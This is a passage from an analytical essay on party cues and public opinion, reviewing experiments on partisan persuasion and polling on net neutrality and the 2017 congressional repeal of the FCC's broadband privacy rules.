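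The effect of party cues also depends on how far apart the parties are. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave participants arguments about oil drilling and about a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They varied the strength of each side's arguments and what they told participants about the parties: nothing, that they were mildly divided, or that they were far apart. In the first two cases, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When told the parties were far apart, people followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and were more confident in their opinion.

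Levendusky's experiment better isolates the effect of how divided the parties are, and its sample was much larger and more representative. In November 2007 he asked 1,763 Americans who identified with or leaned towards a party about five obscure issues, including air traffic control and electricity deregulation. One group saw only background information. The others also saw charts of where members of Congress supposedly stood. There were two versions of the charts, and each party was on the same side of the issue in both. In one version, each party's members were close together and far from the other party's, while in the other the two parties overlapped.

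People who saw the divided parties were four to five percentage points more likely to take their own party's side strongly. People who saw the overlapping parties behaved almost exactly like those who saw no positions at all. So a party cue may have very little effect if the party looks split, as congressional Democrats did on net neutrality in 2006. Levendusky deliberately made the differences between the charts subtle, and he expects larger effects in real disputes. Even so, an effect of four or five points is much smaller than the reversals Cohen found.

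### When the details still matter

John Bullock reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). In two experiments, people read about proposed changes to health coverage for the poor, and Bullock varied both the content of the proposal and the parties' positions on it. People who had real information about the policy were influenced by its content at least as much as by the party cues, and the cues did not seem to stop them from thinking about the policy.

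It is hard to say exactly why Bullock and Cohen disagree. Two plausible reasons are that Cohen's articles described the policy itself in only a paragraph or two, and that he selected students for their partisanship. An experiment Adam Berinsky reported in 2009 falls somewhere between Bullock's and Cohen's. He asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea. Support was 12% to 22% higher when people read that both parties favored intervention than when they read that both opposed it, depending on what else they had read. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties shifted support by 5% to 12%.

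NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a more recent study, by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, which also suggests that people rely less on party cues when they have clear information about a policy. Encouraging participants to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. This fits Cohen's finding that his students read carefully and followed their party anyway.

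The effect of party cues also depends on the issue. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) tested messages on a range of international issues. On some issues, people responded to any expert, even one associated with the other party, while on others only messages with a party label had an effect. An average across many issues may therefore be a poor guide to any particular one.

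Experimental cues also may not resemble the ones people encounter in ordinary life. In work published in 2025, Rasmus Skytte tested party cues as they appear in real news reports. According to Poliscidata's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, most people barely changed their policy views. News stories seldom state a party's position as bluntly as Cohen's did, and readers can easily miss who supported what.

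### An experiment on net neutrality

In the most relevant experiment for technology policy, Kashner and Stalinski tested whether people who form an opinion before hearing from their party are harder to sway afterwards. Net neutrality suited the test because politicians were sharply divided over it, while most voters had barely heard of it and often liked it once it was explained to them, regardless of party.

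In June and July 2022, the researchers recruited 851 Republicans through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. Everyone read a short definition of net neutrality and then saw two blocks of material in random order.

The partisan block was a slide show about the history of the dispute. It attributed the rules to Obama and their repeal to Ajit Pai, Trump's FCC chairman. It included tweets and pictures of politicians such as Nancy Pelosi and Ted Cruz, and pictures of protesters chosen to match the caricature of Democrats in conservative media. The researchers tried to keep out any argument about the policy.

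The other block consisted of two short videos, one for net neutrality and one against. The clips came from the BBC and PragerU, a conservative video producer, but the researchers removed the branding. Participants could not skip ahead and had to write at least 20 words about the argument that convinced them. The best quarter of the answers earned a 60-cent bonus.

At the end, each participant received another 50 cents and could give any part of it to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for net neutrality. By then everybody had seen the same material, so the two groups differed only in the order in which they had seen it. Those who had watched the videos first gave 21.6% of the money on average, and those who had seen the slide show first gave 14.7%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand experiments.

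The difference is less than three and a half cents per person. Kashner and Stalinski (2022) acknowledge that a choice about 50 cents may not carry over to anything people care much about. The result also shrinks to five percentage points without the 200 people who took part in a pilot. Kashner and Stalinski had announced in their registered plan that they would include these people, citing the shortage of Republicans on Prolific.

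A few weeks later the researchers invited the participants to an apparently unrelated survey about technology policy. Half of the respondents took it 30 days or more after the experiment. Support for net neutrality was 66 out of 100 among Republicans who had seen the slide show first, and four points higher among those who had seen the videos first. The evidence for a lasting difference is suggestive but weak (p = 0.085). The two groups did not differ significantly on blockchain voting or carbon capture, which the experiment had not covered.

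The 66 is more striking than the four-point difference, because these Republicans had learned that their party opposed net neutrality before they heard any arguments about it, and they were still clearly in favour a month later. They may have largely forgotten the cue by then, since their average guess of the share of Republicans who supported net neutrality rose from 34% straight after the experiment to 50% in the later survey. One slide show also doesn't replicate years of hearing the same message from politicians and television hosts.

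Kashner and Stalinski repeated the main experiment with 841 Democrats. Donations were 1.5 points higher among those who saw the videos before learning the party's position, but this time the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that Democrats may find it harder to go against their party, or may see less need to give money to a cause it already supports. They also raise a simpler possibility, that most Democrats already liked net neutrality. Their reaction to the videos would then usually match the party's position, so the order would hardly matter.

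Donations can only show the effect of order, because all participants had seen the parties' positions by the time they donated. The effect of the cue itself shows up earlier in the experiment, when participants said which video had the more convincing argument and only half of them knew the parties' positions.

| Found the argument for net neutrality more convincing | Party positions not yet shown | Party positions shown first |
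|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 77.3% | 84.9% |
| Republicans | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Gap in points | 19 | 43 |

The slide show more than doubled the gap between the parties, and Republicans accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. But the gap was still much smaller than the party-line split in Congress. After seeing pictures designed to provoke them and learning that their party opposed the policy, more than four in ten Republicans still preferred the argument for it.

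The reason seeing the videos first helped is less clear. People may interpret an argument differently once they know which side their party is on. They may also want to be consistent with what they have just written, or give more weight to whatever they hear first. Kashner and Stalinski say their design cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters to anyone hoping to keep an issue from dividing the parties, because a balanced leaflet or television report would probably achieve much less if the writing exercise produced most of the effect.

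### Cues from the other party

Republicans in that experiment learned both that their own party opposed net neutrality and that Democrats supported it. Cohen's main study also presented the two parties' positions together. Neither study can show whether people were following their own party or reacting against the other.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) tried to separate the two for climate change, which Republicans have come to doubt much more since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into two measures of scepticism, one quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and one annual from 1986. They then used software to track, among other things, how often party leaders' messages about climate appeared in the news, and compared the timing of these messages with changes in scepticism.

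Cues from Democratic leaders were the most consistent predictor of climate scepticism, including among Republicans. In a passage quoted by ZME Science (2020), Merkley and Stecula report that these cues "lead, rather than follow, public opinion". That order makes it less likely that Democrats were speaking up in response to growing scepticism. This suggests that many Republicans formed their views on climate change partly by seeing that Democratic leaders were worried about it.

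Timing alone cannot show what caused opinion to change. A Democratic climate bill, for instance, would put Democrats in the news and also set off a conservative campaign against it, and that campaign might have changed people's minds. Merkley and Stecula therefore added a cue experiment with about 3,000 Americans, and they conclude that the evidence as a whole supports a backlash against Democratic leaders. The better-known explanation, which the Breakthrough Institute calls the "Merchants of Doubt" narrative, blames conservative think tanks and industry groups for spreading misinformation. The Institute notes that this explanation relies on uncritical journalists to repeat the misinformation. Both explanations could be true, since industry groups may have supplied the arguments while the prominence of Democrats such as Al Gore gave Republicans a reason to accept them.

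If opposing cues are this powerful, a famous supporter can draw attention to a policy while turning the other party's voters against it. Obama's endorsement of Title II publicised net neutrality, but it also marked the policy as a Democratic cause. A campaign led by obscure engineers would have given few people a partisan reason to reject the message, but it would not have reached many people.

### Following leaders or choosing them

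Everything so far assumes that voters adjust their views to fit their party, but some may instead pick the party that fits their views. Experiments that assign party cues at random rule out that explanation for their results, so they show that leaders can influence people, but not that leaders usually do.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys that began before an issue became prominent to test whether voters choose candidates for their policies or adopt the policies of candidates they already prefer. During the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. As the campaign went on, people's views of the proposal matched their choice of candidate more closely. Lenz found that many had learned where the candidates stood and then adopted the position of the one they already preferred.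 There was little sign that people changed candidates to suit their views on Social Security. He found much the same on other policies, though voters did judge politicians on their performance, such as their handling of the economy.

Similar evidence comes from New Zealand, where Satherley and colleagues surveyed the same voters before and after the parties took sides in a referendum on changing the flag. As Kashner and Stalinski recount, some people turned against a position they had previously backed once the question became political. This is also a reason for caution about the remedy Kashner and Stalinski propose, since having an opinion first did not protect these voters.

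Donald Trump's habit of taking both liberal and conservative positions allowed another test. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, told people that Trump held either a liberal or a conservative view on an issue, citing his real statements. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics tended to move toward whichever view they were told he held. If they had chosen Trump because he shared their views, hearing that he took the liberal side should not have made them more liberal.

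Sometimes people's opinions influence their choice of party instead. *Policy Basis of Group Sentiments* cites research finding that views on culture-war issues can change which party people identify with. Fiorina allowed for the same exception on abortion. People have strong moral convictions on these issues and would notice if their party disagreed with them. Few voters seem likely to leave a party over the legal classification of broadband.

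A stronger objection is that people may join a party because of their general outlook, including how far they trust business or government, and later apply that outlook to a new issue without hearing from any politician. Liberals in Cohen's research preferred the generous welfare programme when no party was mentioned. In the net neutrality experiment, the parties were already 19 points apart before the slide show, although some participants may have picked up their party's position years earlier. Part of the gap that polls find between Democrats and Republicans on a new technology rule may therefore have existed before any leader spoke.

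## Whether voters followed their parties on net neutrality

Politicians had divided over net neutrality by 2006, but party leaders seldom argued about it in front of a large audience until President Obama called for strong rules on 10 November 2014. Within days, voters could learn from the news that Obama supported net neutrality and Ted Cruz opposed it. The best test of whether voters later divided too comes from two University of Delaware telephone surveys, one taken about two weeks before Obama's statement and the other a year after.

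### Before and after Obama's statement

In October 2014, 81% of Americans opposed "fast lanes", in which internet providers charge websites or streaming services extra for faster delivery. Progressive Review's *Even Republicans support net neutrality* (2014), a repost of a Washington Post article, puts opposition at 81% among Democrats and 85% among Republicans. Opposing fast lanes means favouring stricter rules for providers, so support for stricter rules was four points higher among Republicans, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

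By November 2015 opposition to fast lanes had fallen ten points to 71%, and Republicans were now more likely than Democrats to accept them. The university's announcement, carried by Newswise, called this a new partisan divide but did not give its size. Delaware Public Media's *UD poll finds large support for "net neutrality"* (2015) reports that Republicans accounted for much of the shift. If Republicans and people who lean towards them made up 40% of the sample, and nobody else had changed their minds, Republican opposition would have had to fall by 25 points, to about 60%, to account for the whole drop. The gap in 2015 was therefore probably no more than about 20 points.

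The Delaware researchers attribute the change to Obama's statement and Cruz's attack on it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan had predicted something similar in a New York Times article quoted in HuffPost's *Americans Kind Of Support Net Neutrality*, writing that people would probably follow their preferred party as they learned where each one stood. His prediction deserves more weight than an after-the-fact explanation, but the surveys can't confirm that Obama's statement caused the change. They had no comparison group of Americans who had missed the statement, and much else happened in those 12 months, including the FCC's adoption of its Title II rules in February 2015 and the start of a presidential primary campaign in which Cruz was a candidate.

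The university also interviewed different people each time, so it could not observe anyone changing their mind. Some people must have changed their minds, because switching parties would not alter the national total, and its ten-point fall is too large to be sampling error in two surveys of 900 people. It is harder to rule out a difference in who answered the phone, since only 8% of those sampled took part in 2014, and 5% to 7% in 2015. The surveys also cannot show whether Republicans were following Cruz or reacting against Obama.

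Another pair of polls supports the Delaware result. YouGov asked Americans about fast lanes for HuffPost on 10–12 November 2014, starting on the day Obama spoke, and found 57% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans opposed. If his statement divided the parties on fast lanes, it took longer than a couple of days. YouGov asked again in December 2017, in the days after the FCC voted to repeal its rules. HuffPost reports that opponents of fast lanes then outnumbered supporters by 61 points among Democrats and by 18 points among Republicans, with leaners included in both groups. If similar shares of each party had no opinion, opposition was about 20 points higher among Democrats. Yet total opposition was 55% in both polls, so the national figure alone didn't show the change.

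### What people had heard

Most voters had little chance to pick up a party cue on net neutrality. *Seize Your Moment, My Lovely Trolls* (Brewer, Young and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2014 only 11% of respondents had heard a lot about the new rules for internet providers, while 45% had heard nothing at all. A year later, after the president's intervention and the FCC's vote, the figures were 14% and 39%.

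The same researchers examined television news coverage of net neutrality in 2014 and 2015. The evening news programmes of the three main broadcast networks carried four stories between them. Fox News, which appeals to conservatives, carried 20, of which seven were mainly against net neutrality, two were in favour and the rest were neutral or mixed. MSNBC, its liberal counterpart, carried 18, half of them in favour and none against. The slant is what one would expect, but Fox News ran too few hostile stories to amount to a campaign against net neutrality.

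The comedian John Oliver probably reached more people. In June 2014 he devoted a long segment of his HBO programme, *Last Week Tonight*, to net neutrality and urged viewers to write to the FCC. The agency's website had crashed by the next day, after receiving more than 45,000 comments. The segment later passed 13 million views on YouTube.

Brewer and colleagues asked internet users in the 2015 survey about "government regulations to achieve net neutrality" and scored the answers from 0 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly favour). They then estimated how much support varied with each characteristic, holding the others, including age, sex and education, constant. The table multiplies their estimates to compare people at opposite ends of each scale.

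| Comparison | Difference in support (0–3 scale) |
|---|---|
| Strong Republican against strong Democrat | −0.30 |
| Very conservative against very liberal | −0.36 |
| Regular Fox News viewer against non-viewer | −0.36 |
| Regular *Last Week Tonight* viewer against non-viewer | +0.63 |

These differences are small, especially since most people are far from the ends of the scales. Watching Fox News explained 2% of the variation in support, and watching Oliver explained 3%. Watching MSNBC made no significant difference. All the measured factors together explained about a quarter of the variation.

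The table may understate the role of party, though. If Republicans learned their party's position from Fox News, holding Fox viewing constant removes part of the effect of being a Republican. When Brewer and colleagues left out media habits, strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed by 0.48 points, and very conservative and very liberal respondents differed by 0.72. A very conservative strong Republican would therefore score 1.2 points below a very liberal strong Democrat, a substantial difference on a three-point scale.

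It's also unclear whether the programmes changed anyone's mind, because people choose what to watch, and those who already disliked cable companies may have enjoyed Oliver more. Among respondents who never watched Oliver, regular Fox viewers averaged 0.69 and people who never watched Fox averaged 1.14. Oddly, the order reversed among regular Oliver viewers, with regular Fox viewers averaging 1.83 and those who never watched Fox averaging 1.56. Brewer and colleagues suggest that Oliver's arguments led viewers to reinterpret what they saw on Fox. But I would not rely much on this result, because only 12% of people who watched Fox at least sometimes also watched Oliver that often, and viewers of both leaned Democratic.

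### Fast lanes or government regulation

The 2015 survey that found 71% against fast lanes also found that 48% of internet users opposed "government regulations" to achieve net neutrality, while 36% favoured them. Many people evidently disliked both fast lanes and the usual means of preventing them. YouGov found the same conflict within individuals in early 2015. Of those who thought providers should not be allowed to prioritise some traffic, only half supported the FCC's new rules against it, while 17% opposed them and the rest were undecided.

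Question wording changed the gap between the parties as well as the overall result. In its November 2014 poll for HuffPost, YouGov asked the same 1,000 people several questions.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose paid fast lanes | 57% | 59% | −2 |
| Providers should treat all data equally | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Providers need more regulation | 31% | 6% | 25 |

Net neutrality appeared either free of party conflict that week or already quite partisan, depending on the question. The 25-point gap probably reflects views on regulation in general more than views on the internet. Rasmussen Reports' *Just 21% Want FCC to Regulate Internet* describes an earlier partisan divide in a poll from December 2010, just after the FCC adopted its first binding rules. Republicans overwhelmingly opposed letting the agency regulate the internet as it does radio and television,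 while Democrats were more evenly divided. That wording was likely to increase opposition, because the FCC's powers over broadcasters extend to what they put on air. Still, the claim that voters divided only after 2014 is true of fast lanes but not of regulation.

Some voters also supported the rules without objecting to their repeal. In May 2018, 60% of voters told the polling company Morning Consult that they supported net neutrality rules, but only 42% said the FCC had been wrong to repeal them. In Morning Consult's *Some Voters Who Support Net Neutrality Aren't Necessarily Opposed to Rule Repeal* (2018), the media scholar Derigan Silver explains that Americans learn to regard government interference in business as bad but like the benefits of regulation. Republican politicians could therefore attack Title II without telling voters that fast lanes were a good idea, and most of them took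 this approach.

### When voters hear both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to find out what voters would think if they knew more. It gave them a short briefing, showed them arguments for and against a proposal, and then asked for a decision. Experts on both sides reviewed the material.

In December 2017, a week before the FCC voted on repealing net neutrality, the Program for Public Consultation told 1,077 registered voters what the existing rules required of internet providers and what they prohibited, such as charging websites for faster downloads. The case for repeal was that the rules stifled innovation and that requiring providers to disclose their practices would be enough protection. The case against was that providers could raise prices and that big companies could pay for speeds their smaller competitors could not afford. Its *Overwhelming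 Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* (2017) reports that 83% opposed repeal, including 75% of Republicans. Because 59% of Republicans found the case for repeal convincing, at least a third of Republicans must have found it convincing but still opposed repeal.

The programme repeated the exercise in March 2018, adding the FCC's argument that the Federal Trade Commission would police unfair practices. *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* (Program for Public Consultation, 2018) reports that 86% now opposed repeal and that opposition among Republicans had risen to 82%. This counts against the idea that voters simply follow their leaders, because a Republican commission had just repealed the rules and the Republicans surveyed had heard its reasoning.

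The American Action Forum, a policy group that opposes Title II, commissioned a poll of 800 voters in June 2018 on the Senate's resolution to restore the net neutrality rules. In the poll, 51% opposed restoring them and 32% were in favour (American Action Forum, 2018). After respondents heard more about the issue, opposition rose to 55%, and even Democrats were opposed, by 48% to 42%.

The table shows the share of each party that opposed repealing the rules or supported restoring them. The last row comes from a third Maryland survey, reported by the Program for Public Consultation.

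| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, December 2017 | 89% | 75% | 14 |
| Maryland, March 2018 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| American Action Forum, June 2018, before briefing | 41% | 30% | 11 |
| American Action Forum, June 2018, after briefing | 42% | 26% | 16 |
| Maryland, early 2022 | 82% | 65% | 17 |

Republican support for net neutrality rules was 82% in one survey and 26% in another three months later. No party cue in the previous section's experiments moved opinion that far. Part of the difference must come from how the pollsters described the choice, since keeping protections against cable companies sounds better than bringing back government regulations. Sponsors on both sides could get the majority they wanted, but the gap between Republicans and Democrats stayed small, at 8 to 17 points.

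### How far apart, and how late

Morning Consult's polls offer the longest trend with a fairly consistent description of the policy. Its *Poll Shows Broad, Bipartisan Support for Net Neutrality Rules* (2017) found 61% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans in favour in June 2017. Later that year, Next TV's *Survey Says* reported 55% and 53%. Morning Consult's *More Than Half of Voters Still Back Net Neutrality Laws* (2022) found 57% and 49% in April 2022, so the gap had grown from two points to eight.

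Part of that growth could be sampling error, which alone could move the gap by six points if each poll reached about 700 supporters of each party. The ten-point drop among Republicans is harder to explain that way. The size of the initial gap is also uncertain, because other polls from around 2017, collected in New America's *The American People Broadly Support Net Neutrality* (2017), already showed gaps of seven or eight points. But the third Maryland survey also found a wider gap in 2022 than in 2018, although it asked about reinstating the rules instead of repealing them.

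Larger gaps appear among people who had followed the dispute. In HuffPost's December 2017 poll, 85% of Democrats who had heard of net neutrality opposed the FCC's repeal, compared with about a quarter of Republicans who had heard of it, a gap of roughly 60 points. The question did not mention either party. Some respondents may have been judging Trump's FCC more than its policy, but the pattern fits Zaller's theory that attentive people divide first. A third of Americans had not heard of net neutrality, and only 43% of the Republicans who had heard of it supported the repeal.

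Voters therefore divided over fast lanes at least eight years after their representatives in Congress did, and by much less. The delay makes it unlikely that Republican politicians took their position from Republican voters, who still overwhelmingly held the opposite view in October 2014. More plausibly, some voters followed their parties once the parties' positions became news. Most Republican voters never went as far as their leaders did. The party gap in the Senate vote of May 2018 was 94 points, but four years later about half of Republican voters still supported the rules.

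## Internet privacy and the party-line vote that voters did not share

In March 2017, nine months before the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, Congress overturned the agency's internet privacy rules. The two disputes involved the same agency, the same companies and many of the same arguments, and Congress split almost entirely along party lines on both. Republican and Democratic voters had come to differ somewhat on net neutrality, but they barely differed on privacy, and most Republican voters opposed their party's vote to overturn the privacy rules.

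### What the rules required

The privacy rules were a by-product of the FCC's 2015 decision to put broadband under Title II. Until then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had overseen privacy across the internet. But the FTC has no power over common carriers, so reclassification ended its authority over internet providers. Reclassification also brought them under Section 222 of the Communications Act, which requires carriers to protect confidential information about their customers.

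On 27 October 2016 the FCC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to apply that section to broadband. The FCC's *Protecting the Privacy of Customers of Broadband and Other Telecommunications Services* (2016) set three levels of consent. Providers needed a customer's express permission (opt-in) to use or share sensitive data, which included browsing history, app use, precise location, health and financial details, and the content of messages. They could use less sensitive data, such as an email address, unless the customer objected (opt-out). They needed no permission to use data for running the service.

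The rules also required reasonable security and gave providers at most 30 days to tell customers about a harmful data breach. Providers could not refuse service to people who would not give up their privacy, but they could offer a discount to people who did, if they explained the terms clearly and obtained consent. AT&T already had such a plan, which charged customers at least $29 a month extra to opt out of some information sharing.

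Tom Wheeler, the FCC's Democratic chairman, said that customers, not companies, should decide how their information is used, according to The Washington Times (2016). The FCC argued in its order that internet providers are in an unusual position because all of a customer's traffic passes through them. Providers know when, where and for how long people go online, which devices they use and which sites they visit. Democrats in Congress added that people can avoid Google or Facebook but often have little choice of provider.

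### The argument about Google

Republicans mainly objected that the rules treated internet providers and websites unequally. Websites stayed under the FTC, which let them use browsing history unless the customer opted out. Under the new rules, Comcast would have needed a customer's permission to target ads based on visits to shopping sites, while Google could have used its own record of the same visits until the customer objected.

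*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai* called this "corporate favoritism". Pai disputed the FCC's claim that websites see only a slice of what people do online, and quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, which thought internet providers were not the main threat to privacy. But the group also called rules for providers "important and necessary", so it was objecting that the FCC had left out Google, not that it had been too hard on Comcast.

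Peter Swire, a privacy expert who had worked in the Clinton administration, gave Republicans better support. In a February 2016 report, he found that providers could see less and less of what their customers did, because websites were encrypting their traffic and people were connecting from several places and devices. Encryption hides the contents of a page, though usually not which site the person is visiting, so his finding weakened the FCC's argument but did not refute it.

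The government can end unequal treatment by tightening the rules for websites or loosening them for providers. Pai preferred the FTC's looser approach, but he also wrote that if the FCC really believed its rules were necessary, the government should hold every internet company to the same standard, and he urged the FTC to do so. Five months later, his party chose to loosen the rules for providers instead.

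### Eleven days in Congress

Republicans used the Congressional Review Act to cancel the rules. The Senate voted 50–48 for repeal on 23 March 2017 and the House voted 215–205 on 28 March. President Trump signed the resolution on 3 April. LegiScan's *Votes* lists 25 sponsors, all Republicans.

No Democrat in either chamber voted for repeal, according to Motherboard's *Here Are the Republicans Who Sold Out Your Online Privacy*, which also names the 15 House Republicans who voted against it. If a vote against repeal counts as support for stricter rules on providers, the gap between the parties was 100 percentage points in the Senate and 93 in the House. A year later, the gap in the Senate vote on restoring net neutrality was 94 points.

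The Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval of a Rule* (2017) shows that little of the House debate was about whether privacy mattered. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led for the Republicans, said everyone wanted to protect it. She argued that the FCC had taken over the FTC's work, that two regulators would confuse consumers, and that the FCC could still punish abuses case by case under the statute. Mike Doyle of Pennsylvania replied for the Democrats that the FTC had no authority over broadband while it remained a common carrier service. The FCC's own new chairman, Pai, had said the agency needed rules before it could enforce Section 222 on personal information.

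Doyle seems to have had the stronger argument in that exchange, at least while Title II applied. But Democrats exaggerated too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that providers tended to share data in aggregate, not person by person, and generally let customers opt out. Most of the rules had not yet taken effect, so repeal mostly kept customers from gaining new protections.

Some Democrats had shared the Republicans' doubts. Blackburn read from a letter that Bobby Rush and other House Democrats had sent the FCC in May 2016, complaining that the proposed rules went well beyond the traditional framework and would be bad for consumers who expected consistency. None of those Democrats voted for repeal the following March. The question had changed from how to design the rules to whether to abolish them, and Democrats may also have become less willing to help a Republican president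 undo Obama's work.

Republicans treated the resolution as part of a wider effort to repeal regulations. Next TV's *House Votes to Repeal FCC Privacy Rules* reports that Kevin McCarthy, the House majority leader, counted it as the fifteenth Congressional Review Act resolution the House had passed that year. The resolution gave members no way to loosen only one part of the privacy rules. Next TV's *Senate Nixes FCC Broadband Privacy Rules* reports that Bill Nelson, a Democrat, asked Senate Republicans to let the FCC revise the rules instead, because providers had already petitioned it to reconsider them.

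The 15 Republican dissenters included Justin Amash and Tom McClintock, who often opposed government power, and more conventional members such as Elise Stefanik. Kevin Yoder of Kansas explained his vote by saying that neither the government nor private business should have people's information without their consent, as quoted in Campus Technology's *House Votes to Repeal Online Privacy Regulations Issued by Obama Administration* (2017). Mike Coffman of Colorado also cited his constituents' privacy, according to Denverite's *How Colorado reps voted on whether internet service providers can track* (2017).

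### What voters wanted

YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults for HuffPost on 31 March, after both votes but before Trump signed the resolution. The table combines figures from HuffPost, the online magazine GOOD, and the Benton Institute's *Republicans’ rollback of broadband privacy is hideously unpopular*, a summary of news coverage. Every row shows support for stricter rules on providers.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
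|---|---|---|---|
| Providers should not share sensitive data without permission | 82% | 84% | −2 |
| The privacy rules should take effect | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Trump should veto the repeal | 80% | 75% | 5 |

News reports gave different figures for Republican opposition to repeal because they drew on different questions. Among Republicans, 72% wanted the rules to take effect and 75% wanted a veto. All three gaps are small enough to be sampling error.

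The second question is the most informative because it included a party cue. YouGov told people that Republicans in Congress had passed a bill to overturn the rules, yet only 15% of Republicans wanted them overturned, the same share as among Democrats. The third question named Trump, whom most Republicans liked. In a Morning Consult poll of 708 Republicans at almost the same time, 79% approved of his performance as president.

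Other surveys show that wording affected the level of support. In Consumer Reports' *Privacy & Net Neutrality Survey* (2017), conducted in May, 80% of Americans said internet companies should need permission to share their data. A smaller majority, six in ten, said providers should not be allowed to sell or share the data at all. Only 15% said they would accept it if customers could opt out without a penalty, which is close to what Republicans said they wanted for everyone. Consumer Reports did not publish the answers by party.

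None of these surveys tested the Republicans' main argument by asking whether Comcast should face tougher rules than Google. Many people who wanted their data protected might have said no. So the polls show that Republican voters disagreed with the result of the repeal, but not that they rejected the argument for it. In one respect the polls supported Pai, who had said that people expect the same privacy whoever holds their data.

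### Why the cue failed

Over half of the more than 1,200 Americans surveyed by Comparitech, a website that reviews privacy products, did not know about the bill, SC Magazine reported. Comparitech ran the survey between the House vote and Trump's signature, when publicity was at its height. But the repeal did attract some opposition. The comedian Stephen Colbert attacked it on his late-night show, and the campaign group Demand Progress claimed to have helped drive thousands of calls to Congress.

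Obscurity can explain why Republican voters had not already changed their minds, but not why they kept the same view when YouGov told them what their party had done. In Zaller's terms, they received the cue but did not accept it, probably because the policy was easy to picture. The students in Geoffrey Cohen's study could see a welfare programme as generous or stingy depending on who backed it, but a phone company selling a list of the websites someone has visited is hard to describe favourably.

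People could also draw on their own experience of the internet. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #170401* (2017), taken from 30 March to 1 April, found that 72% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans assumed that websites tracked what they did. It also found that 68% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with companies following them from site to site. The question covered internet providers and websites together, although the distinction between them dominated the debate in Congress.

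The cue was weak as well. YouGov's question named the party that had passed the bill but gave no reason for the bill and did not mention that Democrats opposed it. Republican politicians had offered voters little more guidance. Trump had not campaigned prominently on repeal. His administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (Trump 2017), issued on the day of the House vote, endorsed the resolution in a few technical sentences about opt-in consent and the identity of companies. During the preliminary debate that day, the Democrat Jared Polis said that few Republicans had come to the floor to defend the resolution. It dismayed some of Trump's keenest supporters online, according to Techdirt's *Trump's Internet Brigades Shocked To Realize The Government Just Sold Them Out* (2017).

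Three days is also a short time for opinion to change. Voters took longer than that to divide over fast lanes after Obama endorsed Title II. If Republicans had needed to defend the privacy repeal for a year, on television and against a prominent Democrat, some of their voters might have come to support it. But the resolution became law within a week of the House vote, and the FCC could not simply bring the rules back, so Republicans did not have to keep defending it. Opinion on privacy can change, as it did when the share of Republicans who thought the government collected too much phone and internet data fell from 66% in 2014 to 33% in 2017, according to YouGov's *Compared to the Obama era, 50% fewer Republicans now think the government* (2017).

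### Maine passes the same idea

In 2019 Maine's legislature passed a bill requiring internet providers to get consent before selling customers' data. This main requirement was much the same as the one Congress had cancelled. ACLU of Maine reported that the House voted 96–45 for the bill and the Senate then approved it 35–0, with every Republican senator in favour.

Two years earlier, no Republican in the US Senate had voted to keep a similar requirement. As with the state net neutrality laws, Republicans could support Maine's bill without siding with the FCC or Obama. The bill was also a separate proposal, while the federal requirement was one of more than a dozen regulations the party was trying to repeal. The Maine House vote shows that consent rules could meet substantial opposition even without those complications.

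### Why Congress has no general privacy law

Federal privacy laws protect some kinds of data, such as medical records and children's information, but no general law covers what most companies may do with Americans' personal data. Politicians of both parties say they want one. In May 2017, weeks after leading the repeal in the House, Blackburn introduced a bill that would have required both internet providers and websites to get users' opt-in consent to use their browsing history. This was consistent with the argument that providers should face the same rules as companies like Google. The bill would also have overridden state privacy laws. It made no progress in Congress.

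The disagreement since then has mostly been about two questions. The first is preemption. Companies want a single national standard so they do not have to follow a different law in each state, and Republicans have generally agreed. Democrats have tended to want a federal floor that states can exceed. California's Democrats care most about this because their state has one of the strongest privacy laws in the country.

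The second question is who may enforce the law. If only the FTC and state attorneys general can bring cases, enforcement depends on their budgets and leadership. A private right of action lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law. Many Democrats think privacy rights mean little without it, while many Republicans and most business groups expect it to enrich lawyers and punish companies for trivial mistakes.

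The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue over the collection of their fingerprints and face scans without consent. They can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The total can become enormous when a company has millions of users, and Facebook settled a case over its photo-tagging feature for $650 million. Supporters say such sums make companies take the law seriously, while opponents say they are out of proportion to any harm the users suffered.

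The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was built on a compromise in which Republicans got preemption and Democrats got private lawsuits. It would have replaced most general state privacy laws. It would also have let individuals sue for actual losses rather than fixed sums, but only after a two-year delay and after notifying regulators, who could take over the case. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53–2 in July 2022. Both opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats.

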